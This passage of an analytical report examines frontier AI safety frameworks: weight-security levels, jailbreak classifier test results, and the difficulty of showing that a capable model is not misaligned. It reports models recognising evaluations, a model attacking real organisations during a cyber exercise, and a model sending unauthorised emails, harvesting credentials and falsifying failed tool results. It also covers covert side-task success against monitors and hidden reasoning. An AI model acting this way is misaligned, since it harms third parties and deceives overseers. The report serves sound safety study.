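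At SL3 a company assumes that the attacker may already be inside, perhaps as an employee, so it lets fewer people and programs access the weights. At SL4 it also builds critical protections into hardware instead of relying on ordinary software, because states know of software flaws that nobody else has found. At SL5 it isolates the weights from the outside world.

Limiting outgoing data is fairly simple and could hinder even a very capable attacker. If the weights fill two terabytes and the hardware lets out only one megabyte a second, an attacker who controlled every computer inside would still need 23 days to copy them out, which gives the company time to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they would be very useful and hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm it.

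### What "currently not possible" means

RAND concluded that achieving SL5 is "currently not possible", but it published a table of SL5 measures, leaving out any that required novel research or might not be feasible. Several of the measures still had to be developed, because RAND did not think off-the-shelf products could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. RAND expected some of the work to take years and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies.

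*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that SL5 requires counterintelligence support that only a government can provide, to protect against infiltrators sent by states. It also argues that companies have little incentive to pay for protection that mostly benefits others.

RAND identified a gap in technique for models that serve the public. At SL5, a company keeps weights on an isolated network except when customers are using the model, and RAND recommended developing specialised hardware to protect the weights then. Until that hardware exists, a developer could avoid much of the problem by not releasing the model. This would be expensive but would not require a new technique.

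It is also uncertain whether the listed measures would be enough. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. At the extremes, some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The evidence that could settle this is mostly secret. Many national security specialists told RAND that the vast majority of major state attacks they knew of had never been made public. So nobody can say with confidence that SL5 measures would work, which means they are not yet a technique in the strict sense.

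That uncertainty would be a good reason for a company not to promise that its weights were safe from every state, but it does not explain leaving out the measures altogether. In 2024 RAND wrote that existing frameworks lacked concrete plans for security, and it offered its levels as a rough blueprint. The following year, Anthropic's entry for models that could help state weapons programmes still listed no measures.

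### Progress towards SL4 and SL5

Companies do not say publicly which level they have reached. In the talk *Security*, the leader of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that perhaps a few had started on parts of SL4. The task force is a non-profit group that brings together developers, data-centre operators and government specialists.

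The task force, founded in March 2025, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the task force's first draft of the requirements, assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 people who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and have expertise years ahead of anything public.

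The draft is mainly for companies close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues think states would have strong incentives to steal these companies' models. Google recommends SL4 for models that can fully automate AI research. RAND defines SL4 as stopping most of a state's standard operations, so it might not be enough if a state made stealing a model a top priority.

Under the draft, a company would keep its weights in "enclaves", isolated areas inside a network that has no connection to the outside. Only code the company had tested and signed could run there. A physical limit would restrict how much data could leave each enclave, and staff would have to move anything larger on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites.

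An auditor could check many of these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues thank contributors including the head of information security at OpenAI and the deputy head at Anthropic. These contributors may not endorse the whole draft, but both companies evidently have staff who know what a list of SL5 measures could look like.

The draft also shows that some techniques are still missing. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly in 2024 that confidential computing was the next strategic step, although it was not ready for production. By 2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still relied on the host computer's processor for part of the protection, which is a weakness if an attacker controls that computer. Commercial products also did not protect against physical attacks. Chip designers need years to add such features, so AI developers have to ask for them early.

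Thiergart and colleagues also do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. The draft lets a company's own security chief certify its sites, and they are unsure whether this gives meaningful assurance.

Thiergart and colleagues say that no existing technique fully solves one problem. An attacker might plant material in the data that a company brings in from outside, to corrupt its models or sabotage its research. They require the company to isolate and screen new data, but write that "breakthroughs in adversarial robustness are necessary" to deal with the threat fully. The problem has more to do with sabotage than with theft, so a company could list SL5 measures against theft without solving it.

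Anthropic's recent security work has mostly put known measures into practice. In February 2026 the company listed several candidates for its "moonshot" projects, including continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles, a study of using confidential computing throughout a model's development, and a trial in which staff would use models only through an interface, without direct access to the raw weights. RAND had recommended a similar interface at SL3, two levels below the top.

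The two projects Anthropic chose, the small-scale trial of extreme security and the system for checking which weights produced an output, have led to some practical changes. By October it had listed the controls it would need for extreme security and begun installing them. It was also signing all the model output that moves through its internal systems, and this had already exposed one harmless fault. It added the physical security of data centres to the improvements it is working on for July 2027. *AI Security Priorities* counts physical isolation among the measures that companies cannot implement independently. Anthropic's prototypes suggest that companies can do some of this themselves, although the trial did not concentrate on physical protection.

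In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, attributed the difficulty to a lack of time. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would reach the thresholds for state weapons programmes and automated research within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He referred readers to RAND's report for a description of the security needed.

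Karnofsky was defending a change he had pushed for, so he had a reason to stress the cost. But the task force's target of 2028 or 2029 also implies a long wait, and Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research. On that schedule, the models will exist two or three years before the facilities that could protect them.

Securing a model's weights would not protect everything worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to the methods and know-how that make AI systems better. These are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a thief can sometimes learn them from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Limits on outgoing data do little to prevent that. The problem is most serious for a model that automates AI research, because its discoveries might help a rival as much as its weights would.

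### How Anthropic filled in ASL-3

ASL-3 is an example of a company turning a list of intended safeguards into working ones. In October 2024, a year after its first list, Anthropic published a more detailed, non-binding plan for four layers of protection against misuse: access controls, real-time filters, slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks.

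All four were part of the safeguards that Anthropic activated in May 2025, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The most important were the filters it calls Constitutional Classifiers, which can block an answer while the model is still writing it. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that separated prohibited uses from clearly acceptable ones, with a category in between for uses that might be legitimate but were relevant to weapons. It then trained the classifiers on artificial conversations it had generated for each category. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

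Organisations with a legitimate need could get exemptions after Anthropic checked their identity, security and past conduct. Besides running its reward scheme, Anthropic hired companies to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets. It aimed to strengthen the classifiers against a new jailbreak within days or weeks.

Anthropic added more than 100 controls to protect the weights. Employees who needed access to them had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their permission expired automatically. Work computers ran only approved software. Security and related roles made up 5.2% of staff, within the planned range of 5% to 10%. Most of these measures were standard practice at security-conscious companies. Anthropic considered only its limits on outgoing data unusual and experimental. It called them preliminary and expected to need time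 to make them strict enough to stop a theft.

The security target was modest, however. ASL-3 was supposed to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted state hacking. It did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, nor about ten other groups with comparable resources. It also excluded employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so ASL-3 was weaker than SL3 against the people best placed to steal a model.

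Anthropic justified leaving out the most capable groups by saying further testing should confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous. That argument could not apply to a tier that begins when a model can substantially help a state's weapons programme.

Anthropic also did not fully specify its test. Its 2025 policy required evidence that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. In a footnote, Anthropic said it had not fixed the number of testing hours or the result that would count as a pass. It argued that a sensible standard would depend on how well it could detect jailbreaks and how fast it could fix them. The 2025 test was less specific than the one in its 2023 policy.

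Karnofsky credits the framework with much of the progress on filters. Researchers worked on the classifiers largely because of pressure from the framework, which also helped get departments with other priorities to cooperate. He considers the results for security mixed, partly because staff disagreed about the goal. Some thought ASL-3 should stop a skilled employee with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic would probably have met even without the limits on outgoing data. A promise can therefore push a company to develop a technique, but only if its staff agree on the goal and think they can reach it.

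### What the classifier tests found

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original system, which Anthropic tested over thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks. It was promising, but it added about 23% to the computing power needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of ordinary requests.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four systems, the first of which was their own version of the original design. They asked attackers to find a single strategy that would make a model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another model graded the answers against a checklist for each question. An answer counted as harmful if it covered at least half as much of the checklist as an answer from a model without safeguards. A strategy that worked on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk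 vulnerability.

The original design used separate filters for the user's prompt and the model's answer. Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with a single filter that judged the answer in the context of the prompt. To save money, they then added a smaller filter that screened every exchange and passed only the suspicious ones, about 10%, to a larger filter.

In the final system, a linear probe does the screening by applying a simple formula to the guarded model's internal activity. The model has already done most of the computation to write its answer, so the probe adds almost none. The probe passed about 5.5% of real traffic to the larger filter.

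| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Strategies that worked on all eight questions | Cost compared with the original | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 4, after 27 hours on average | 100% | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer judged together | 2 in 226,000 | 1, after 100 hours | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then larger one | 5 in 569,000 | None | 27.8% | 0.036% |
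| Probe, then larger filter | 1 in 198,000 | None | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and fairly certain. The improvement in robustness is less certain because the final system's figure depends on a single vulnerability, which an attacker found after 30 hours. If that system had been exactly as weak as the original, 198,000 attempts would have turned up three or four vulnerabilities on average, but there would have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also guarded different models, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and rewards between tests. Still, attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a strategy that worked on every question.

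Cunningham and colleagues also tested their probe on about 7,000 exchanges recorded during earlier attacks. When they set it to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Those attackers had not been trying to beat this probe, so attackers who could adapt to it would probably do better.

The refusal rates are averages over all users. A rate of 0.05% means one refusal in 2,000 requests, which few people would notice, but biologists and chemists are likely to be refused more often than average. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other filters did, even though it was calibrated to the same overall rate.

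### From novices to funded experts

Anthropic designed its ASL-3 safeguards to stop people with basic technical training. The specialists it consulted said that making such weapons is slow and prone to failure and requires knowledge at many stages, so a novice would need the model's help repeatedly. Anthropic therefore concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks, which work reliably on most questions in a field, rather than on blocking every commonly available fact.

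An expert already knows most of the process and may need help with only one difficult step. A filter that is good at interrupting a long course of instruction might have only one chance to stop the expert. The expert's question could also look like legitimate research, so a stricter filter would block more scientists.

Jailbreaks tend to make models less capable, which protects against novices more than against experts. On a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of questions correctly in normal use, 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. An expert could discard many of the wrong answers that a novice would have trouble recognizing. Cunningham and colleagues also expect that attackers could develop jailbreaks that reduce the model's abilities less.

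A funded team also has more time. Finding a strategy that worked on all eight questions took 27 hours on average against the original system and 100 hours against the next one. That would discourage many amateurs, but it is less than three weeks' work for one employee. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that expert attackers outside the reward scheme did find universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and substantial effort. A determined group could therefore do more than the table shows.

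Anthropic's automated attacker, which matched the company's human testers in a day or two, is further evidence of this. Anthropic began the project because it might one day have to stop "state-sponsored threat actors with large teams", which its reward scheme could not simulate. Such a tool helps a defender find weaknesses before a release, but a state could build one too.

Some of the other ASL-3 safeguards also work less well against a secretive group. Rewards and searches of public forums reveal jailbreaks that people report, sell or share, but a state team would keep its jailbreaks secret, so Anthropic would have to detect them through monitoring. Vetting can also fail, because a state might place someone in a laboratory that is exempt from the filters. RAND's list of threats includes a similar tactic, in which attackers get someone hired by their target.

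Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem in its Roadmap, saying it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". Karnofsky was as pessimistic about filters withstanding state programmes as about protecting the weights from them. So for a model on general sale, the lack of a test for safeguards against expert misuse probably does reflect missing technique.

Developers could write cruder measures into a framework today. They could keep a model with the most dangerous abilities inside the company, block whole areas of science for ordinary users, or offer those areas only to a few organisations that they supervise closely. OpenAI, for example, restricted advanced cyber work with Astra to vetted users. Such restrictions would still require careful vetting and secure weights, and the developer would lose customers.

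## Showing that a highly capable model is not misaligned

Security and filters keep dangerous people from using a model's abilities. They help much less if the model itself has dangerous aims, and no method measures those aims directly. The affirmative case that Anthropic first asked for in 2023 is meant to show that a model is not misaligned. Missing technique explains the lack of detail about this safeguard better than it does for any other unspecified safeguard at the top tiers, and most of the evidence comes from developers' attempts to write such a case.

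### What an affirmative case must establish

A misaligned model could cause a catastrophe only if it had aims that led to one, the ability to act on them and a way past the developer's safeguards. Researchers call arguments that try to rule out the first condition alignment arguments, the second capability arguments and the third control arguments. When models could not finish an hour's programming without help, developers could rely almost entirely on the capability argument, because models that weak were harmless whatever their aims. A top tier begins roughly where the capability argument fails, and Google's "Future work" tier began where a control argument failed too.

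Misaligned aims are hard to rule out partly because they may not always affect a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, distinguishes coherent misaligned goals, which a model would pursue in many situations and take care to hide, from context-dependent misalignment, where a model would behave badly only in certain situations and might make no effort to hide it elsewhere. A long record of good behaviour is some evidence against coherent misaligned goals. It is much weaker evidence against misbehaviour in rare, untested situations, which Anthropic knows of no way to rule out completely.

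### Why passing tests proves little

If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent tests, we can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about one in 1,000 situations like those in the tests. At a million tasks a day, it could still misbehave up to about 1,000 times daily. Passing more tests would lower this limit, but only for situations that resemble the tests.

A model that can tell when it is being tested is a bigger problem. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous aims, and assumes that such a model would misbehave in any test it did not recognise. The model passes ten tests. If a dangerous model would recognise only half of them, its chance of passing all ten is about one in 1,000, and the developer's estimate should fall to about 0.01%. If it would recognise 95% of them, its chance of passing all ten is about 60%, and the estimate should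 fall only to about 6%. Even 6% is probably too low, because a model that recognises one artificial scenario will probably recognise others built in the same way.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This is a different quantity from the 95% in the example, because a model can consider a possibility without being sure of it. A model that was equally suspicious during ordinary work could not save its bad behaviour for real use, so the worrying case is a model whose suspicions are usually right.

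A more relevant figure for the same model is how often awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. To estimate this, Anthropic had an AI investigator examine transcripts of its automated audits with tools that read the model's internal activity, and a second AI judge whether such awareness had shaped a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it had in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, readers can't correct for any distortion in the results.

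A model that thinks nothing around it is real may behave worse, so the direction of the effect is not obvious. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its usual practice at the time, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards used on Anthropic's public models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

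Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so its mistake about the simulation cannot be the whole explanation. Models from other companies behaved similarly. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning shows that it thought the situation was simulated.

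That advice removes an excuse for bad results, but it doesn't make good results more trustworthy. Anthropic's most direct remedy is to find patterns of internal activity associated with a model's belief that it is being tested, suppress them, and rerun the test. It ran most of its important evaluations of Opus 4.6 with and without this suppression. If a model behaves the same in both cases, that is reassuring, provided the researchers suppressed all the relevant patterns. Anthropic also based some scenarios on real work inside the company and used software to discard unrealistic steps.

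### The 2024 sketches

In 2024, before Anthropic had a model that needed an ASL-4 safety case, Roger Grosse posted *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* on the company's alignment research blog. It sets out hypothetical arguments for deploying a model that might be able to cause a catastrophe. Grosse did not present them as policy, and admitted that none fully addressed the risk of sabotage.

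One sketch would use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, to show that the model is not reasoning about how to deceive or undermine its developers. Researchers would need to break the model's internal activity into understandable parts, then search a very wide range of situations for the parts associated with deception. They would also need to show that the search works, for example by testing it on models deliberately trained to deceive.

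Nobody could support the assumption that the search would miss nothing important. A tool can show that deceptive reasoning is present, but if it finds none, the search may have missed it. Success on models deliberately trained to deceive would help only if a model that became deceptive by accident had similar internal workings.

Another sketch rests on the claim that training gave the model no incentive to develop dangerous aims. The developer would have to check each stage of training for rewards that favour deception or the pursuit of power, and run experiments to show that models trained this way do not pick up such habits. The difficult assumption is that the developer can predict how a model will apply what it learned in training to new situations. Anthropic's later research on what it calls natural emergent misalignment gives a reason to doubt this, because models that learned to cheat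 on training tasks also began to misbehave in other ways.

The remaining sketch relies on control, and would need evidence that the safeguards around a model would hold even if the model tried to defeat them.

These sketches are better evidence of missing technique than the omission in Anthropic's policy. The company's own researchers wrote down the kinds of argument they would want to make and conceded that these fell short, when they had little to gain from saying so.

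### A case for a real model

Anthropic began writing such arguments for actual models in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models the company had deployed by that summer, as practice for obligations its policy might later impose. It concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic also meant the conclusion to cover some future models, within a stated scope.

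The work described in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. Bowman reported that current models could already "do a lot of quite scary things" if unmonitored, and that the usual division into capability, alignment and control arguments was inadequate for them. A developer could now need parts of all three arguments at once for a model below the top tier.

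The next report covered Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had struggled to place below the AI R&D-4 threshold. The company had already promised a report meeting that threshold's standard for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5.

The resulting report defines sabotage as a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. For example, a model might hold back effort on safety research or plant weaknesses in code that a later misaligned model could use. Anthropic again put the overall risk at "very low but not negligible", based on four main claims.

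| Claim about Claude Opus 4.6 | Main evidence | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's current training is unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent aims | The record of earlier models, a review of training tasks, and experiments in making misaligned models on purpose | Aims |
| The company's assessment found no such aims | Simulated scenarios, some study of the model's internals, monitored use and outside testing | Aims |
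| The model could not have hidden them from that assessment | Careless mistakes, poor results when told to do something covertly, weak hidden reasoning | Limited ability |
| The model could not easily carry out ambitious harm despite the safeguards | Weak hidden reasoning, and limits on long and complex plans | Limited ability |

The claim about training starts from earlier models. Anthropic thought people had used these widely enough for it to have seen warning signs. The company calls this "not a fully general form of argument". The argument works only when a new model closely resembles one with a good record and is not dramatically more capable.

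Anthropic also argued that its reinforcement learning tasks were too narrow to reward a model for seeking power. To check this, it had Claude Opus 4.5 read the training code and score the tasks from 0 to 100, where 100 meant very likely to encourage power-seeking or an urge to reshape the world. No task scored above 18, though the grader failed to run on a small minority. Anthropic admits that it has no precise definition of a narrow task, so the scores are one model's opinion on a vague question.

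The alignment assessment did find that Opus 4.6 sometimes sent unauthorised emails and aggressively collected credentials for other systems. It also falsified the results of tools that had failed, and in a few tests it knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. Anthropic's explanation is that the model was overeager to finish its tasks. This is plausible, since in the cases Anthropic knew of, the model apparently did not try to hide its actions from a monitor that could read its reasoning. Anthropic judged that such failures were unlikely to contribute to any of the paths to catastrophe it had considered. That judgement looks like a less reliable guide to Opus 4.6's successors after the incident at AISI five months later, when a more capable model attacked real people in pursuit of an assigned task.

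Anthropic tested whether its auditors would notice a hidden aim by having them examine models that its researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. An automated auditor found the planted quirk in seven of ten cases without human help. One of the three it missed was a model that secretly held back on research. This behavior is easy to mistake for a lack of ability, and it is one of the forms of sabotage Anthropic was worried about. In a later exercise, a person working with an automated auditor correctly identified all three saboteurs and both harmless models, but the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. All the models in these exercises were also weaker than Opus 4.6.

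Much therefore depends on the claim that Opus 4.6 was too limited to hide a misaligned goal. In the SHADE-Arena test, researchers told it to complete a secret side task while appearing to work only on its main one. It succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its thinking, and 16% when it had no chance to think first. Anthropic inferred that a model with a real hidden goal and similar skill would almost certainly be caught, because it would have to succeed repeatedly. Anthropic also conceded that the test did not provide strong evidence, because it had no human results for comparison and had not specially trained the model to do its best. A second test, of misbehaviour too rare to appear in an evaluation, went so badly that Anthropic had no confidence in the results.

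The evidence about the model's reasoning was stronger. Anthropic has little confidence that models give a full account of their thinking, but it made the narrower claim that Opus 4.6 could not do sophisticated step-by-step reasoning without writing it down. When researchers replaced the model's written reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, it did just as well, so it was probably not hiding information in its choice of words. Meaningless filler, such as a string of numbers, helped it somewhat, which suggests that it did some reasoning without writing it down, but this reasoning was much weaker than what it wrote out.

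These claims are less independent than they appear in the table. An assessment that finds no dangerous aims is weak evidence that the model has none, unless the model was incapable of hiding them. The evidence about aims therefore depends partly on the model's limited ability, and the argument gets weaker as models improve. That was acceptable for Opus 4.6, whose limits Anthropic could still observe, but it makes the argument poorly suited to a tier that a model enters by being more capable.

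METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), based on an unredacted copy from Anthropic, found the evidence generally clear but concluded that more analysis would improve the report in places. METR received another version on 3 March and reviewed that too. Outside review evidently led to changes, but only after the model was on sale.

### The same argument for stronger models

Before Mythos 5's release in June, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on its capabilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved before. But it made some poor choices on an open-ended research problem, and METR thought it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR based this conclusion partly on the general trend and on information from Anthropic,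 because its tests were no longer hard enough to establish it.

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Its argument distinguishes more cases than the one for Opus 4.6. Anthropic thought its safeguards were "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that it already knew about or that might appear only in some contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from severe misalignment that was present in all contexts and that nobody had noticed.

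The safeguards provide modest comfort in that worst case. The argument is mainly about the models' aims, because it depends on the separate claim that unnoticed misalignment of this kind is very unlikely. Anthropic says the report's limitations include the risk that models recognise tests and the possibility that it has underestimated their covert abilities. It also warns that the relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which would undercut any reassurance from earlier models. The report includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch errors of reasoning but can hardly count as independent evidence of whether Claude models are trustworthy.

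Outside reviewers had very different amounts of access to the evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers with this level of access can look for gaps in an argument, but they have to rely on the company for the facts.

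METR had much fuller access when it assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It disagreed with Anthropic about their capability, finding it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's estimate of the acceleration inside the company as about 1.9 times, and potentially up to three times. A model that does much of a company's research has more opportunities for sabotage, and its developer can no longer take much reassurance from the limits of its abilities.

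Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 as "low" in November. Nine months earlier, it had rated the risk from Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". Mowshowitz tentatively accepted the new rating but objected to Anthropic's decision that the model had not reached the threshold for automated research. He also complained that these assessments come down to "vibes", because Anthropic collects a great deal of data and then makes a judgement, though he thought most of the judgements were good. His complaint still applies to the test column, which lacks a result that would have led Anthropic to a different answer.

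### What the tools can show

Interpretability once seemed the most promising solution to this problem, because a method that could read a model's reasoning directly would not depend on the model's behaviour in tests. In its report on Opus 4.6, however, Anthropic said that it did not understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive verdict from them. It compared its position with that of neuroscientists, who cannot yet rule out deception in a person by studying the brain.

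Anthropic's interpretability team had aimed to understand neural networks fully, by splitting them into parts and explaining how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has moved towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

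Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar "strategic pivot" a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and towards methods that solve particular problems. The people best placed to produce the evidence Grosse's interpretability sketch called for have therefore stopped making it their main goal. This suggests that developers should not expect that evidence soon, although neither team has shown that a full explanation is impossible.

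Lindsey's reasons for the change also affect Anthropic's February case for Opus 4.6, which relied on the model being bad at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic used this weakness to argue both that the model could not have concealed its aims and that the safeguards would catch it. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI's tests of Astra gave similar results. Better tools for reading internal activity could make up for the loss of this evidence, which is partly why Anthropic's team now gives them priority.

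AISI's researchers see the same trend across the models they test. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on interviews with 25 experts to assess how developers might lose the ability to audit and monitor their systems. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. They also state that "alignment is not solved". So the technique is missing, and some of the substitutes developers have relied on in the meantime are getting worse.

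Interpretability is more useful after something has gone wrong. Investigators who know that a model attacked a real company can look for what it was representing internally at that moment, and Anthropic's team has put a lot of effort into such investigations. Making an affirmative case that a model is not misaligned is much harder, because it requires showing that no such thoughts will occur in situations that have not arisen yet.

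A developer could still publish a partial test. For instance, it could promise that before it relies on a new model, its auditors will examine a set of equally capable models, some of which a separate team has secretly trained to pursue a goal and conceal it. The auditors would have to identify nearly all of the models trained this way. Anthropic has run small versions of this exercise with weaker models. Such a test would have a pass mark, and an outsider could run it. But it has the same weakness as the 2024 sketches, because nobody knows whether a goal that a model acquires by accident would look like one that researchers trained into it.

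## Reasons other than missing technique for leaving a tier blank

When Anthropic's researchers try to write an affirmative case and explain where it falls short, they give direct evidence that a technique is missing. A blank tier is much less direct evidence. Getting from the blank to the missing technique takes an argument like this one:

1. The tier is blank, because the developer has named a dangerous capability without saying which safeguards would be enough.
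2. A developer that knew of a sufficient safeguard would have written it down.
3. Therefore the developer knows of no sufficient safeguard.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all left their top tiers blank at some point. These blanks show missing technique only if developers write down what they know. Even then, they show only that the developers themselves lack the technique, because outsiders may know more. RAND, for example, had published measures against state-backed thieves a year before Anthropic left its entry on state weapons programmes without safeguards.

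Anthropic's leaders and defenders have given several reasons why a company might know more about safeguards than it writes down, and there are others they have not stressed.

### Waiting until the models are closer

In 2023, a defender of Anthropic's first policy argued that companies should write their rules in stages because they can only see so far ahead. Anthropic gave much the same reason in February 2026 for having left ASL-4 largely undefined. The history of ASL-3 supports this explanation, since Anthropic's list of ASL-3 safeguards became far more specific between 2023 and 2025, as the models that would need them got closer.

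Waiting can't be the whole explanation, because ASL-4 did not go the way ASL-3 did, according to Holden Karnofsky's account of the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He reports that the urgency and focus of the ASL-3 work had disappeared. The ASL-4 goals were "daunting and abstract", and staff could either attempt long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort or improve security gradually and hope the requirements would not apply soon. Anthropic removed the tier after the models had come closer to it without the safeguards becoming clearer.

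It makes sense for developers to wait before specifying filters, because these depend on what a model can do and how people try to misuse it. Secure hardware takes chip designers years to produce, so waiting to specify it makes little sense.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares the AI company to a car travelling at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and argues that the driver ought to stop. The comparison points to a weakness in the case for waiting to write the rules. If a company can't yet tell what the next tier needs, it has a reason to delay building the model as well as writing the rules.

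### Keeping freedom to choose

Karnofsky thinks a rigid promise is useful only if its author foresaw the future correctly, and that otherwise it makes the right action harder. He thinks a promise based on a wrong forecast can take up the time of the employees who care most about safety, tempt others to follow only the letter of a rule they find unreasonable, and turn people against safety policies in general.

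Anthropic's first year under its policy gives some support to the idea that a company may leave safeguards unspecified because specific commitments are easier to break. In October 2024 Anthropic listed the ways it had fallen short of its own policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late and replaced some placeholder tests without updating the policy, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that these shortfalls posed at most minimal risk, then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. A company that had promised only to test its models "regularly" would have had no such shortfalls to report.

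Critics pointed out a drawback of this freedom as early as 2023. They noted that, because the first policy set no minimum for its definition of ASL-4, Anthropic could have described the level in a sentence, named an improved version of a training method it already used, promised better security and carried on. A pause that ends when the company publishes a document commits the company to very little. One critic wanted Anthropic to promise instead to solve a named research problem, with a stated way of verifying the solution, or to pass a specific test with a specific score. For security, the critic suggested setting a minimum amount that a state would have to spend to steal the model, checked by an independent group.

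The defender who had talked about fog conceded that the ASL-4 section was only a promise to specify safeguards later, expected people to argue over whether Anthropic had got them right when it did, and hoped that an independent body would be setting the standards by then. Anthropic never published a full set of ASL-4 safeguards, and no such body exists.

The gap also let people read more into the policy than Anthropic had written. A critic commenting on Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. Employees had also said that Anthropic aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and would pause if it could not. The critic had always thought this goal unachievable, and knew people who had planned their work assuming that Anthropic's weights would be safe from China. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whose 2023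 comments the critic quoted, replied that he had only been describing the pause conditions in the text. He thought that the policies had always depended on governments turning them into regulation, and that this had become extremely unlikely.

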